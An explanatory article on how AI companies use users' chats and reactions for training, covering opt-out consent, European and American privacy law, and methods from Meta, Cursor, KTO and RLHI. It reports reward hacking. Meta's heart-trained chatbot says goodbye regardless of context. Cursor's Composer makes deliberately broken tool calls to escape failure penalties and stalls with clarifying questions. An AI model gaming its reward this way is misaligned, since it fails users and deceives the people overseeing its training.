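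Most users are probably not well informed. The programmer and blogger Simon Willison argues that people using an app look for the shortest path to what they want and treat any dialog box as something to get past. He was writing about a different ChatGPT option, a checkbox that made shared conversations discoverable, but users would treat a training pop-up the same way. The label "Improve the model for everyone" also includes the benefit but leaves out that the user's conversations supply it. Even a careful reader can't find out which stage of training a chat will enter.

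OpenAI's main switch makes specific consent almost impossible because it treats different training uses alike. A user might be glad to let OpenAI learn from a thumbs-down on a bad translation but object to having an entire conversation in the pretraining text, where a model could memorize parts of it. The rating exception has the same problem, because rating one answer also gives permission to use the rest of the conversation.

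Users can mostly refuse without penalty, which is the best feature of the present arrangements. ChatGPT users can opt out and keep their chat history, and Copilot users keep every feature. Gemini users who refuse lose access to later chats, because Google's Keep Activity setting controls both training and whether future chats appear in the user's activity. Someone who wants to be able to look up last month's conversation therefore has to leave training on. In 2023, ChatGPT also had a single setting for "chat history and training". OpenAI later separated the two, which shows that a company can offer chat history without requiring users to allow training.

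Opting out of training works only for the future and does not remove anything from a model that has already learned from the user's data. Deleting a conversation can also come too late. OpenAI normally removes deleted chats from its systems within 30 days, but Notebookcheck notes an exception for chats that the company has already de-identified and separated from the account.

In September 2026, OpenAI published an AI-generated solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge of Anthropic, had used OpenAI's products. OpenAI denied having looked at the pair's data to find its proof. But according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026), it conceded that it "cannot rule out" that de-identified data from their use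 had helped to improve its models, though it considered this unlikely.

Buckmaster said he had asked about training and received no answer, but stressed that he was not accusing anyone. Smithsonian Magazine's *AI may have solved a longstanding math problem* reports that OpenAI gave the New York Times a more strongly worded statement a day later. Andreas Thom, a mathematician at TU Dresden, raised a similar question about another of OpenAI's proofs. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports his allegation that the company gave him a misleading answer about whether his private ChatGPT sessions had entered the training data. Both men had a strong reason to ask and the attention of the press, yet they could not easily find out what had happened to their data. Their accounts do not show that OpenAI's models learned either mathematician's ideas from their conversations.

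### The case for sharing

The companies argue that everyone gains when users share their data. OpenAI says that training on users' content makes its models more accurate, safer and better at solving those users' problems. Anthropic says that real conversations help it detect harmful content and flag fewer harmless conversations by mistake. GitHub says it has gained from using Microsoft employees' data.

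These benefits are plausible. A programmer in a less common language may get better suggestions because others who use it left data sharing on, and a chatbot that learns from complaints about unclear medical explanations could help patients who have never rated anything. The argument also supports an opt-out default. Since people benefit from better models whether or not they contribute, many would never bother to opt in, even if they had no objection. The company would then have less data, from a small and probably unusual group.

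But the business exemption weakens this argument. Large customers use the improved models while their own data stay out of training, so mainly individuals contribute to what benefits "everyone". The companies also profit from the improvement and share none of it with users. GitHub also argues that its approach matches "established industry practices", but this shows only that its competitors do the same.

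OpenAI has changed how its help page describes the arrangement. In March 2026, the page referred to what happens "when you share your content with us". It now refers to users who "allow" the company to train on their content. The newer wording is more accurate because it mentions training, but since the company trains on content unless users opt out, they can "allow" this without ever having heard of it.

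### European law: consent or legitimate interest

In the EU, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. One such basis is consent, which the regulation defines much like the test above. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and withdrawing it must be as easy as giving it. Silence, inactivity and pre-ticked boxes do not count. The EU's Court of Justice confirmed this for pre-ticked boxes in 2019, in a case about cookies on a site run by the online lottery company Planet49. A training setting that is on by default would not count as consent for the same reason.

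Companies with opt-out defaults therefore rely on another legal basis, legitimate interest, which does not require the user's consent. The company must pursue a lawful interest, must need the personal data to achieve it, and must show that the interests and rights of the people concerned do not outweigh its own. GitHub now tells users in the European Economic Area and the UK that it relies on this basis to develop AI. Leaving the setting on does not count as consent, but offering an opt-out helps the company argue that its use of the data is fair.

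The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national privacy regulators, examined this reasoning in its Opinion 28/2024 of December 2024. Ireland's regulator had asked for the opinion after a dispute with the social network X, which had been training Grok on Europeans' public posts. The Board concluded that legitimate interest can justify developing an AI model, but only after a case-by-case assessment. It said regulators should ask whether the developer could have reached its goal with less personal data and what people could reasonably have expected. It warned that a mention in a privacy policy does not by itself create such an expectation.

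The opinion also lists measures that can tip the balance in the company's favor, including an unconditional right to opt out and a delay between collecting data and training on it, so that people have time to opt out. By this standard, ChatGPT's switch and GitHub's month of notice should both help those companies' case. The rating exception looks weaker, because a person who has opted out has good reason to expect that the company won't train on their conversation, even if they rate an answer. No European court or regulator appears to have decided that point.

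The Board said that if a company trains a model unlawfully, regulators can fine it, restrict its data processing, or order it to erase the dataset or even the model. Whether later use of such a model is lawful depends partly on whether anyone could still extract personal data from it. These powers give developers a strong incentive to have a valid legal basis for training, although an order to delete a major model would be an extreme step.

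The GDPR also generally forbids companies to process sensitive information, including data about health, religion and sexual orientation, unless a specific exception applies, and legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions. People tell chatbots about all of these things, but the Board left this issue out of its opinion.

Europeans can also ask companies to erase their data. OpenAI's *Right to be forgotten and personal data removal from ChatGPT* describes a form for asking the company to keep certain personal information out of ChatGPT's answers. OpenAI decides each request individually, weighing privacy against freedom of expression and the public interest. A successful request changes ChatGPT's answers, which is different from removing a conversation's influence on the model's weights.

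In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would state explicitly that companies can rely on legitimate interest to develop and operate AI, subject to the same balancing of interests, and would give people an unconditional right to object. It would also create a limited exception for sensitive data that remain in a training set despite efforts to remove them. For chatbot users, the change would largely write the present opt-out model into law, with a firmer right to refuse but no requirement that companies ask first.

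Italy's case against OpenAI shows how uncertain the existing rules are. The country's privacy regulator, the Garante, blocked ChatGPT for about a month in the spring of 2023, and OpenAI gave Europeans a way to object to training on their data before the service returned. In December 2024 the Garante fined the company 15 million euros, partly because it had trained ChatGPT on personal data without first identifying an adequate legal basis. OpenAI appealed, and a court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026. The ruling does not bind regulators in other countries, and the Irish regulator now leads supervision of OpenAI, which has its European headquarters in Dublin.

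### American law: notice and honesty

The United States has no general federal privacy law, so users' rights depend largely on where they live. California's Consumer Privacy Act lets residents find out what data a company holds about them, correct it, have it deleted, and stop the company from selling it or sharing it for targeted advertising. It does not give adults a general right to stop a company from training on data collected through its own product. A company must disclose why it collects data, and its use of the data must be reasonably necessary and proportionate to those purposes or compatible ones. A chatbot maker that discloses training in its privacy policy can therefore justify training on user data much more easily in California than in Europe.

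Under the Act, a company cannot obtain valid consent through "dark patterns", meaning designs that undermine a person's ability to choose. A large "Accept" button above a small preset toggle might be a dark pattern, but this rule applies only where the law requires consent, and the law usually does not require it for ordinary training on an adult's chats.

Many people use their rights to access and delete their data. OpenAI's *California privacy rights reporting* (2026) states that the company received about 1.6 million access requests and 752,000 deletion requests worldwide in 2024, and that it fulfilled 98% of the deletion requests at least in part. These figures concern stored data and don't show how many of the deleted conversations OpenAI had already trained on.

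The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In February 2024, its staff warned AI companies that they may be breaking the law if they start training on customers' data and tell them only through a "surreptitious, retroactive amendment" to their terms. The warning reflected the staff's reading of existing law and did not create a new rule.

Neither Anthropic's change nor GitHub's fits that description well. Both companies announced their new terms, notified users and gave them time to refuse. GitHub also limited its change to data from April 24 onward. Anthropic faces slightly more legal risk because its terms extended to old chats that users resumed, although it disclosed this. The warning would apply more directly to a company that overrode opt-outs without telling anyone. If ChatGPT's switch did turn itself back on, American regulators could ask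 whether OpenAI had kept its promise to respect users' choices. A software fault would not necessarily be a complete defense, since a practice can be deceptive without intent.

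## Turning clicks into rewards

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every new answer the model writes, but a user's click scores only one answer, already written by an earlier model. To score the new answers, a company can train a second model, called a reward model, to predict clicks, or it can release new versions so often that users score their answers directly. Meta has published details of the first approach, and the code editor Cursor has done so for the second. A third method skips the reward model and trains the chatbot on stored thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings.

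### What a single click leaves out

In a preference pair, the prompt and the judge are the same for both answers, so the difference in the verdict must come from the answers. A single click has no such control. Someone who gives a recipe a heart may have liked the recipe, but they may also have asked an easy question, be in a good mood, or feel grateful for an earlier message from the chatbot. Users also differ in whether they give a thumbs-up to any usable answer or only to the best ones.

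Clicks are also rare, which makes the lack of a click hard to interpret. If about one message in a thousand gets a heart, the other 999 include bad answers, ordinary ones, and excellent ones to people who got what they needed and left. A model trained on this data learns how likely a click is, which depends on the kind of conversation as well as the quality of the answer. For example, a correct explanation of a tax form may get fewer hearts than a kind word after a breakup.

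Han and colleagues at Meta tested how much the missing comparison matters. They took a public Anthropic dataset of preference pairs, kept one random answer from each pair, and labeled it 1 if it had won and 0 if it had lost. A reward model trained on these single answers picked the better of two answers only about 3% less accurately than one trained on the full pairs. The gap became marginal with more than 100,000 examples.

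This is encouraging, but it tests only one of the problems. Every example had a label from someone who had seen both answers, whereas a product's users usually see one answer and nearly all of them leave no label.

### Predicting hearts at Meta

Han and colleagues wanted a reaction that was common enough to train on, easy to interpret and linked to lasting satisfaction. They compared hearts, thumbs-up and thumbs-down by checking whether new users of the Meta AI chatbot were still active in their second week. Users who gave hearts to a share of first-day answers ten percentage points higher had 8% higher odds of still being active. The same difference was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. These are correlations, and people who give hearts on their first day may stay because they already like chatbots.

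The team then trained a classifier, a model that sorts examples into categories, to estimate the probability that an answer would get a heart. They built it from a version of Meta's Llama 3 with 8 billion weights. Each example contained up to ten earlier turns of the conversation, the latest prompt, the answer, and a label of 1 if the user had left a heart or 0 if not. The loss works as it does for preference pairs, with "heart" or "no heart" in place of the judge's choice.

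At the natural rate of 0.1%, a million messages would contain only about 1,000 hearts, and a classifier that always predicted "no heart" would be right 99.9% of the time. The team therefore raised the share of hearts to 10%, or 100,000 of its million examples. Collecting that many hearts without duplicates takes roughly 100 million messages.

Raising the share of hearts inflates the classifier's probabilities, and the size of the effect is easiest to see in odds, meaning the chance of a heart divided by the chance of no heart. In ordinary traffic the odds are 1 to 999. In the training set they are 1 to 9, which is 111 times higher. If the team otherwise sampled at random, a well-fitted classifier will overstate the odds by that factor for every message. For a score s, the real odds are

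s / (1 − s) ÷ 111.

A score of 0.5 corresponds to odds of 1, so the real odds are 1 to 111 and the real chance of a heart is about 0.9%. A score of 0.9 means a chance of about 7.5%, and a score of 0.1 means only 0.1%, the average for all messages. The correction never changes which of two answers scores higher, so a developer choosing the best of several answers can ignore it, but anyone using the score to forecast how many users will react needs it.

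On 5,000 later conversations, the classifier would score a message with a heart higher than one without about 85% of the time. Some of that success may come from recognizing conversations in which people tend to leave hearts, whatever the answer. The team also found that the classifier was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and concluded that it was probably useful only for tone and style.

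The classifier was even better at comparing whole models. The researchers had ten versions of Meta's chatbot answer the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the classifier's average score for each version with the change in hearts when users tried it. The correlation was 0.95, where 1 is a perfect linear relationship. Meta could therefore predict, before releasing a model, whether users would give it more or fewer hearts.

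Ten models is a small sample, and Meta had not trained any of them to earn hearts. A score that predicts hearts very well for such models can become less reliable once a model is trained to raise it, because that model may learn to produce answers that the classifier overrates.

### Training on hearts

Han and colleagues then used the classifier as a reward for training a Llama 3 model with 70 billion weights. They combined this reward for hearts with two others, for helpfulness and safety, which were based on annotators' judgments. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The model generated four answers to each prompt, and training made the answer that the relevant reward model scored highest more likely, with the usual penalty for drifting from the starting model.

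The researchers trained three versions, each with weights of 0.7 on helpfulness, 0.3 on safety, and either 0, 0.1 or 0.3 on hearts. They then randomly assigned users to the versions and collected reactions to at least a million prompts for each.

| | Heart weight 0 | Heart weight 0.1 | Heart weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts from users | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
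| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The gains are small in absolute terms. Hearts rose from about 1,000 per million answers to 1,097 with the lower weight and 1,280 with the higher one. The 95% confidence interval for the smaller increase runs from below 1% to almost 19%. The real uncertainty is probably larger, because Han and colleagues treated every prompt as independent even though one enthusiastic user can leave many hearts. The 28% increase with the higher weight is much more certain.

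Percentages of a reward score mean little because its zero point is arbitrary, so the 4% and 16% losses of helpfulness that Han and colleagues describe are less informative than the differences between the scores. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, a gap of 0.25 means an annotator would prefer the original model's answer to the heavily heart-trained one's about 56% of the time. With the lower weight, the figure is just under 52%. The 28% increase in hearts therefore came with a modest loss of quality as annotators judge it.

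The training mostly changed the chatbot's personality. Its answers became more cheerful and used more exclamation marks, while their length barely changed. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. Both heart-trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

The clearest failure was that the model learned to write goodbyes such as "Bye! Sending Love!" whether or not the conversation was over. Users often leave a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. When a user typed gibberish, the version that gave hearts the most weight in training wished them a fantastic day and said goodbye, then did it again after each new message. This is reward hacking, which means scoring well on the training reward without doing what the reward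 was meant to measure.

The classifier also marked down justified refusals, since few people give a heart to a chatbot that refuses their request. The researchers tried to remove such examples with a safety filter, but it helped only slightly, so they relied on the separate safety reward to counteract the bias. For the goodbyes, they suggested counting the heart score only when an answer was also helpful, but left this for later work. In practice, they tried several weights to see how high they could go before the answers became strange.

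### Why another Meta team kept clicks out of the reward

A later Meta project was more cautious. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 successive versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team aimed to increase engagement, meaning how many people chatted and how much. They trained classifiers to predict five reactions: hearts, thumbs-up, thumbs-down, written feedback, and whether the user continued the conversation within ten minutes. They used only the classifiers for thumbs-up and continued conversations, and decided that even these were unsuitable as direct rewards in reinforcement learning.

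They gave four reasons. Users rarely gave a thumbs-up to a clarifying question but often gave one to the final answer, so the classifier favored long answers over useful questions. Users also often clicked at the end of a conversation, when thanks and flattery are common. The balance of positive and negative reactions differed greatly between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the classifier could score answers by the type of conversation. Finally, it gave too much weight to how satisfied the user had seemed in earlier messages. All four problems arise because, without a second answer to the same prompt, a classifier can easily credit the answer with something that came from the situation.

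Nie and colleagues therefore relied mainly on annotators' comparisons. They used the click classifiers only to help choose among several candidate answers, then fine-tuned the model to imitate the chosen ones. Clicks still influenced the model, but training did not keep pushing it towards whatever the classifiers overrated.

Annotators' judgments didn't prevent reward hacking either. The reward model scored the twelfth version's answers higher than the previous version's in 70.7% of comparisons on user traffic, above the usual 50% to 65%. On conversations from internal testers, the figure was 43.7%. When Meta released this version to some of its users, active users chatted 2.9% less on average. The team now treats unusually high win rates as a warning sign and tries to stay below 65%.

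The two projects disagree less than they seem to. Han and colleagues found that a small weight on hearts did little damage, but a larger weight produced the same kind of artifacts that worried Nie and colleagues. Together, the results suggest that click classifiers are good for comparing finished models and choosing among answers, but risky as a training target.

### How Cursor Tab learns when to stay silent

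A code editor gets far more reactions than a chatbot does. Cursor's autocomplete feature, Tab, predicts what a programmer will do next and suggests it, and the programmer accepts the suggestion by pressing the Tab key. SpaceX completed its purchase of the company in August 2026 (Cursor, 2026), and the product is now called Grok Build (Bonifacic, 2026).

Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that Tab handled more than 400 million requests a day. Users accept or reject every suggestion it shows, so the company doesn't have to wait for the few who volunteer ratings. It also doesn't need a classifier to predict reactions, because it uses the actual reactions as rewards.

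Cursor wanted to show fewer bad suggestions because each one interrupts the programmer. In 2022, GitHub Copilot addressed this problem with a separate filter, which used 11 features, such as the programming language and whether the user had accepted the previous suggestion, to score each suggestion and hid any that scored below 15%. Cursor instead trained the suggestion model itself to show nothing when the programmer was unlikely to want a suggestion.

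In the simplified example that Jackson and colleagues give, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. Let p be the probability that the user accepts. The average reward for showing the suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = 0.75p − 0.25 + 0.25p = p − 0.25.

The average reward is positive only if p, the chance of acceptance, is above 0.25. A suggestion with a 40% chance of acceptance earns 0.15 on average, so showing it is better than showing nothing. One with a 10% chance loses 0.15 on average, so showing nothing is better. A model trained to maximize this reward will therefore make a suggestion only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%, even though nobody gave it that rule or asked it to estimate a probability.

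The threshold depends only on the ratio of the two rewards. If an accepted suggestion gets a reward of a and a rejected one gets −b, the model should make a suggestion when p, the probability of acceptance, is above b / (a + b). With a = 0.5 and b = 0.5, it should make a suggestion only when acceptance is more likely than not. The company decides how much interruption a good suggestion is worth, and the model learns from users' reactions which suggestions meet that standard. Cursor's real reward also takes into account the size of a suggestion and the possibility of jumping to another place in the code.

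### Why the data must be fresh

Cursor trains Tab with a policy gradient method. In this field, a policy is a model that chooses actions, and here the actions are showing a particular suggestion or showing nothing. The method estimates which change to the model's weights would raise the average reward, using the formula

∇J = E[R · ∇ log π(a | s)].

J is the average reward, s is the state of the user's code, a is the action, R is the reward it earned, and π(a | s) is the probability the model gave that action. ∇ stands for the direction in which to change the weights. An acceptance makes the suggestion more likely in similar situations, and a rejection makes it less likely.

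The average, E, has to be taken over actions chosen by the model being trained. Suppose the old model mostly completed single lines, and the update makes it suggest whole functions more often. The stored reactions are nearly all to single lines, so they contain little information about whether programmers want whole functions. Cursor therefore has to release the new version, collect people's reactions, and use them for the next update. A round of release and data collection took 1.5 to 2 hours.

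Meta found a similar benefit from newer prompts. Nie and colleagues trained the same starting model on two sets of prompts, one from conversations with the latest version and one from conversations with earlier versions. In a live test, the model trained on the newer prompts got 10.6% more use per active user. A large archive of old reactions is therefore less useful for this kind of training than its size suggests, and a company with many active users has an advantage that a competitor can't easily buy.

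The method also requires some randomness in the model's choices, because the model can learn only from suggestions that users have seen. Some of the suggestions a programmer sees are therefore experiments, which the programmer grades in the course of normal work.

The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, and users accepted a 28% higher share of them, so the number of accepted suggestions hardly changed (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01). If users had previously accepted 30 out of every 100 suggestions, for example, they would now accept about 30 out of 79 and ignore 49 instead of 70. The gain was mostly fewer interruptions, which was Cursor's goal. Jackson and colleagues don't describe how they made the comparison or how uncertain the figures are.

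Acceptance is also an imperfect measure of good code, since a programmer can accept a line and delete it a minute later, or keep it and find a bug in it a month later. Rejection is even less clear. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open version of the same idea, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user does something else or doesn't press Tab within ten seconds. A programmer who spends longer than that reading a suggestion is therefore recorded as rejecting it.

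### Composer and its five-hour cycle

In March 2026, Cursor described a similar method for Composer, a model that works as a coding agent, reading files, running commands and editing code in response to written requests. Developers usually train such agents in simulated coding environments. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues point out in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it. Training on real sessions avoids having to guess how that person would react.

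Each cycle starts with billions of tokens from users' sessions with the current version. Cursor uses such large batches because individual reactions are a noisy guide to whether the agent did well. It converts the reactions into rewards, updates all the model's weights, and tests that the new version isn't worse. If the new version passes, Cursor releases it to users who let the editor choose their model. The cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer may work with several versions in a day.

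In a live comparison for Composer 1.5, the agent's edits remained in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and response times fell by 10.3%. Edit retention is arguably a better measure than Tab's acceptance rate, because a retained edit has lasted through at least some further work. The improvements are small, though, and Cursor gives no sample sizes or error margins. Small gains per version may be enough for a company that can repeat the cycle several times a day.

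Composer also learned two ways to game its reward. One involved tool calls, the structured requests an agent makes to read a file or run a command. Cursor originally discarded sessions with an invalid tool call, presumably because they looked like technical faults. The model learned to make a broken call on tasks it was likely to fail, which removed the session from training and avoided the penalty for failure. Cursor fixed this by counting such sessions as failures.

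The other problem was that Composer learned to put off risky edits by asking the user to clarify the request. Part of the reward depended on the code it wrote, so it couldn't be penalized for code it hadn't written. A good agent should ask when a request is ambiguous, but the reward never made it worthwhile to stop asking and start editing, and the share of sessions with edits fell sharply. Cursor noticed the decline in its monitoring and changed the reward until the rate stabilized, but it didn't publish the new formula.

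Both tricks have the same structure as the Tab reward. If doing nothing earns zero and a likely failure earns less than zero, a model trained on that reward will learn to do nothing. This is the desired result for autocomplete, but an agent asked to fix a bug is supposed to try, so a reward that lets it avoid a penalty by doing nothing is flawed.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacking is a greater risk with live users but also harder to get away with, because people who are trying to finish their work notice when an agent doesn't help. Each trick then effectively becomes a bug report. This holds only if the reward captures what users want, which is in doubt. Meta's results are a counterexample, since real users gave the most hearts to the version that kept saying goodbye, and the researchers discovered the problem by reading the answers.

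User reactions are only part of what Cursor uses to train its models. For Composer 2.5, Cursor used 25 times as many synthetic tasks as for Composer 2, including some in which the agent has to rebuild a feature deleted from a working program. Users' sessions can also be used in training in other ways. Cursor reports that Grok 4.5, which it trained jointly with SpaceXAI, learned from trillions of tokens of Cursor data showing how people interact with code and software tools.

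### Training directly on thumbs

Few companies can release a new model every few hours, but most have a stored collection of ratings. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, most of that feedback is a thumbs up or thumbs down on a single answer. Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO) trains on such ratings without a separate reward model. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *KTO* as an alternative to Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), a popular method that also needs no reward model but requires preference pairs.

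KTO gets its name from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky, whose prospect theory describes how people judge uncertain outcomes. According to the theory, people judge an outcome as a gain or loss relative to a reference point, each further unit of gain or loss matters less than the last, and losses usually hurt more than equal gains please. KTO applies this pattern to answers. It first measures how much more likely the model has become to write a rated answer y to a prompt x:

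r = ln(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)).

As before, π is the model in training and π₀ is a frozen copy from the start. The loss for each rating is then

thumbs-up: λ₊ · [1 − σ(β(r − z))]

thumbs-down: λ₋ · [1 − σ(β(z − r))]

where σ is the logistic function. The number z is the reference point, β controls how quickly the effect levels off, and λ₊ and λ₋ set how much each kind of rating counts. Training reduces the loss by making answers with a thumbs-up more likely and those with a thumbs-down less likely.

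At the start of training, the two models are identical, so r and z are both zero and every rating has a loss of 0.5 if both λs are 1. Suppose training then makes the model eight times as likely to write a certain answer, so that r is about 2.08, and raises z to 0.5. With β at 0.1, the loss is now 0.46 if the user gave that answer a thumbs-up and 0.54 if it got a thumbs-down. Calculating the loss for a rating doesn't require a second answer for comparison.

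The reference point, z, partly replaces the missing comparison. It measures how far the model has drifted in general. Ethayarajh and colleagues estimate it by pairing prompts with answers to other prompts. If the model becomes more likely to write cheerful text in response to anything, those mismatched answers also become more likely, so z rises along with r and the loss barely improves. To reduce the loss much, the model has to learn what made this answer good for this prompt.

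The λs correct for lopsided data. If a company has one thumbs-up for every ten thumbs-down, Ethayarajh and colleagues recommend counting each thumbs-up 10 to 15 times as much as a thumbs-down. Praise then has 1 to 1.5 times the total weight of complaints. Prospect theory would suggest the opposite, as does the *Hitchhiker's Guide*'s explanation that a thumbs-down should have the stronger effect. Ethayarajh and colleagues suspect that producing good answers matters more on most tests than avoiding bad ones, but they suggest giving complaints more weight for tasks such as preventing toxic answers.

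KTO did at least as well as DPO in most of the paper's tests, on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights. For one of the models, KTO used only 10% of the good examples and still beat DPO trained on the full set of pairs. Another experiment kept only one answer per prompt, which cut KTO's data by 72%. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the KTO model's answers to reference answers 63% of the time, compared with 60% for DPO. The margins of error were three to four points, so this shows only that KTO kept up with DPO on much less data.

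One likely reason is that KTO largely ignores extreme cases. The logistic function is almost flat at both ends, so a rating that strongly contradicts what the model has learned hardly changes the weights. This is useful if somebody pressed the wrong button, but KTO treats the same rating the same way if it comes from an expert who liked an unusual, correct answer. When users disagree about an answer, KTO's default settings also favor the majority.

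Researchers still use KTO, and *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) extends it to programming. But Ethayarajh and colleagues made their thumbs-up and thumbs-down labels from research datasets, mostly by labeling the winner of each pair as good and the loser as bad. KTO doesn't need a second answer for comparison, but it also doesn't account for users who never rate answers. A company that counted every unrated answer as a thumbs-down would train its model to avoid many answers that people were happy with.

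## Turning corrections and conversations into training examples

Many people who never rate an answer still tell the chatbot what was wrong with it. If someone replies "shorter, and with sources", a developer learns that the answer was too long and lacked references, which a thumbs-down would not have shown. But the reply doesn't contain a better answer for the model to learn from, so researchers have a language model write one, using the complaint as its instructions.

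### One complaint, step by step

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (Jin, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes a method of this kind from Meta, Reinforcement Learning from Human Interaction (RLHI). For example, a user might ask why honeybee colonies die in winter, get eight paragraphs without references, and reply "shorter, and with sources".

First, a language model classifies the reply as a new request, a retry with feedback, a retry without feedback, or praise. This one is a retry with feedback. Asking how to build a beehive would have been a new request. Repeating the question word for word would have been a retry without feedback, which suggests that the answer failed but doesn't show how to fix it.

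Next, a model revises the eight paragraphs to address the complaint. It is instructed not to mention the complaint, to follow safety rules even if the user suggests otherwise, and not to make the answer much longer unless the user asked for that. It might produce two paragraphs that cite three studies.

A reward model then scores both versions. If the original gets 0.8 and the rewrite 1.4, for example, the rewrite stays because it scores higher. Jin and colleagues also drop pairs in which the original was short or scored very low, and pairs whose scores differ by more than 1, because these often come from unclear prompts.

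Finally, the rewrite and the original become a preference pair, with the rewrite marked as better. Both count as answers to the question about honeybees, and the complaint is left out. The model therefore learns to give a short answer with references before anyone asks for it.

Other users might have preferred the eight paragraphs. RLHI therefore adds a persona to each pair, a summary in up to five points of how this user likes the assistant to respond. A model inferred these points from the user's earlier messages. If the persona includes a preference for short answers, the model being trained can learn to be brief with people who want brevity rather than with everyone.

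None of these steps checks whether the three studies exist. A reward model that can't look them up may score an answer with invented references higher than one with none, so a reasonable request for sources could teach the model being trained to make them up.

### The persona-conditioned loss

Jin and colleagues train on these pairs with a version of DPO. Written as a quantity to minimize, the loss for one pair is

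−ln σ(β[r(y⁺) − r(y⁻)]), where r(y) = ln(π(y | x, p) / π₀(y | x, p)).

Here x is the conversation before the model's answer, p is the persona, y⁺ is the rewrite, and y⁻ is the original answer. The other symbols mean the same as in KTO, so r measures how much more likely the model has become to write a given answer. The formula is the Bradley–Terry loss for reward models, with β times r in place of the score.

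The two models start out identical, so both r values are 0 and the loss is 0.69. Suppose training makes the model three times as likely to write the short answer about honeybees and half as likely to write the long one. Then r(y⁺) is 1.10, r(y⁻) is −0.69, and the difference is 1.79. With β at 0.1, the loss falls to 0.61. Because p appears in every term, these changes apply most directly when the prompt includes a similar persona.

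RLHI has a second method for the many requests that get no useful follow-up. The model writes 64 answers to the request, and a reward model that has been given the persona scores them. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers become the pair. The user contributes a request and a history of preferences, but does not judge any of the answers.

### Free access in exchange for conversations

Chatbot companies rarely publish their users' conversations, so most public research on corrections relies on two collections that academics began in 2023. For one of them, *WildChat*, Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024) put two chatbots on Hugging Face, one running GPT-3.5 Turbo and the other GPT-4. Anyone could use them for free without an account. In return, users had to agree to data collection and then confirm in a second window that their data could be published. In a little over a year, the researchers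 gathered about a million conversations from some 205,000 IP addresses. They suspended the GPT-4 service for several months because of its cost.

Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023) collected another million conversations for *LMSYS-Chat-1M* over five months, on a free website where people could chat with 25 models or compare two side by side. The researchers didn't pay users, but encouraged them to return by regularly publishing a leaderboard of the models. Users consented by accepting the site's terms of use.

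WildChat's users were offered a clearer exchange than most people with a commercial chatbot account. They got access to a paid model and were told about publication in a separate window. The agreement was still broad, since it covered product development and let the researchers keep the data for as long as necessary.

WildChat's conversations are not typical of chatbot use. Zhao and colleagues believe that most of their users had links to the IT community, and that anonymity attracted people with requests they wouldn't make under their own names. In *AI Fiction in the Wild*, Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026) found that more than a third of the English conversations in the dataset's first release involved generating fiction, much of it for a small number of heavy users.

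### How often people correct a chatbot

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*, were among the first to look for corrections in these logs. One of them read 300 LMSYS conversations, kept 223 after removing offensive and non-English ones, and found 101 pieces of feedback, only nine of them positive. They then used a language model to extract about 174,000 examples from the whole collection. Liu and colleagues later used the paper's four types of complaint.

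At Microsoft, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *WildFeedback*, had GPT-4 look for nine signs of satisfaction and nine of dissatisfaction in WildChat.

| Study | What the researchers examined | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Don-Yehiya and colleagues | 223 LMSYS conversations | 35% of conversations contained feedback |
| Shi and colleagues | 148,715 WildChat conversations with more than one turn | 13% of conversations contained feedback |
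| Jin and colleagues | User messages in WildChat | 26.51% were retries with feedback and 1.25% were praise |
| *WildReward* | 10,000 follow-up messages in WildChat | 17% were negative and 1% positive |

Jin and colleagues classified 27.07% of messages as initial requests, 40.40% as new requests, and 4.77% as retries without feedback. Of the follow-ups, 36% were retries with feedback, about twice the share of negative messages in *WildReward*. That share was 83% after the fifth turn, which suggests that long conversations consist mostly of people trying to get an answer right.

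Part of the difference comes from how broadly Jin and colleagues define feedback. In one of their examples, a user asks what wearing a hood means in a fictional world, then asks how different social classes there see it. The researchers label the second question a retry with feedback. *WildReward* treats relevant follow-up questions as a sign of interest, and so as mildly positive. The same message could therefore count against an answer in one training set and in its favor in another.

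### From imitating answers to rewriting them

In 2023, a developer could simply train a small model to imitate the answers in the logs. Zhao and colleagues did this with a Llama 2 model and got slightly better results on a standard test than Meta's own chat version. This no longer works well because the logged answers come from old models, though the users' requests and complaints have kept more of their value. When researchers at ETH Zurich and elsewhere fine-tuned the newer Qwen3-4B on answers from WildChat, its win rate on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, fell from 38% to 19%.

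Don-Yehiya and colleagues trained models to imitate only answers that users had praised, about 8,400 of them. A human judge preferred the trained models to the original ones in 69% to 82% of comparisons. But the originals were base models that had not been trained to act as assistants, so training on almost any good conversations might have helped.

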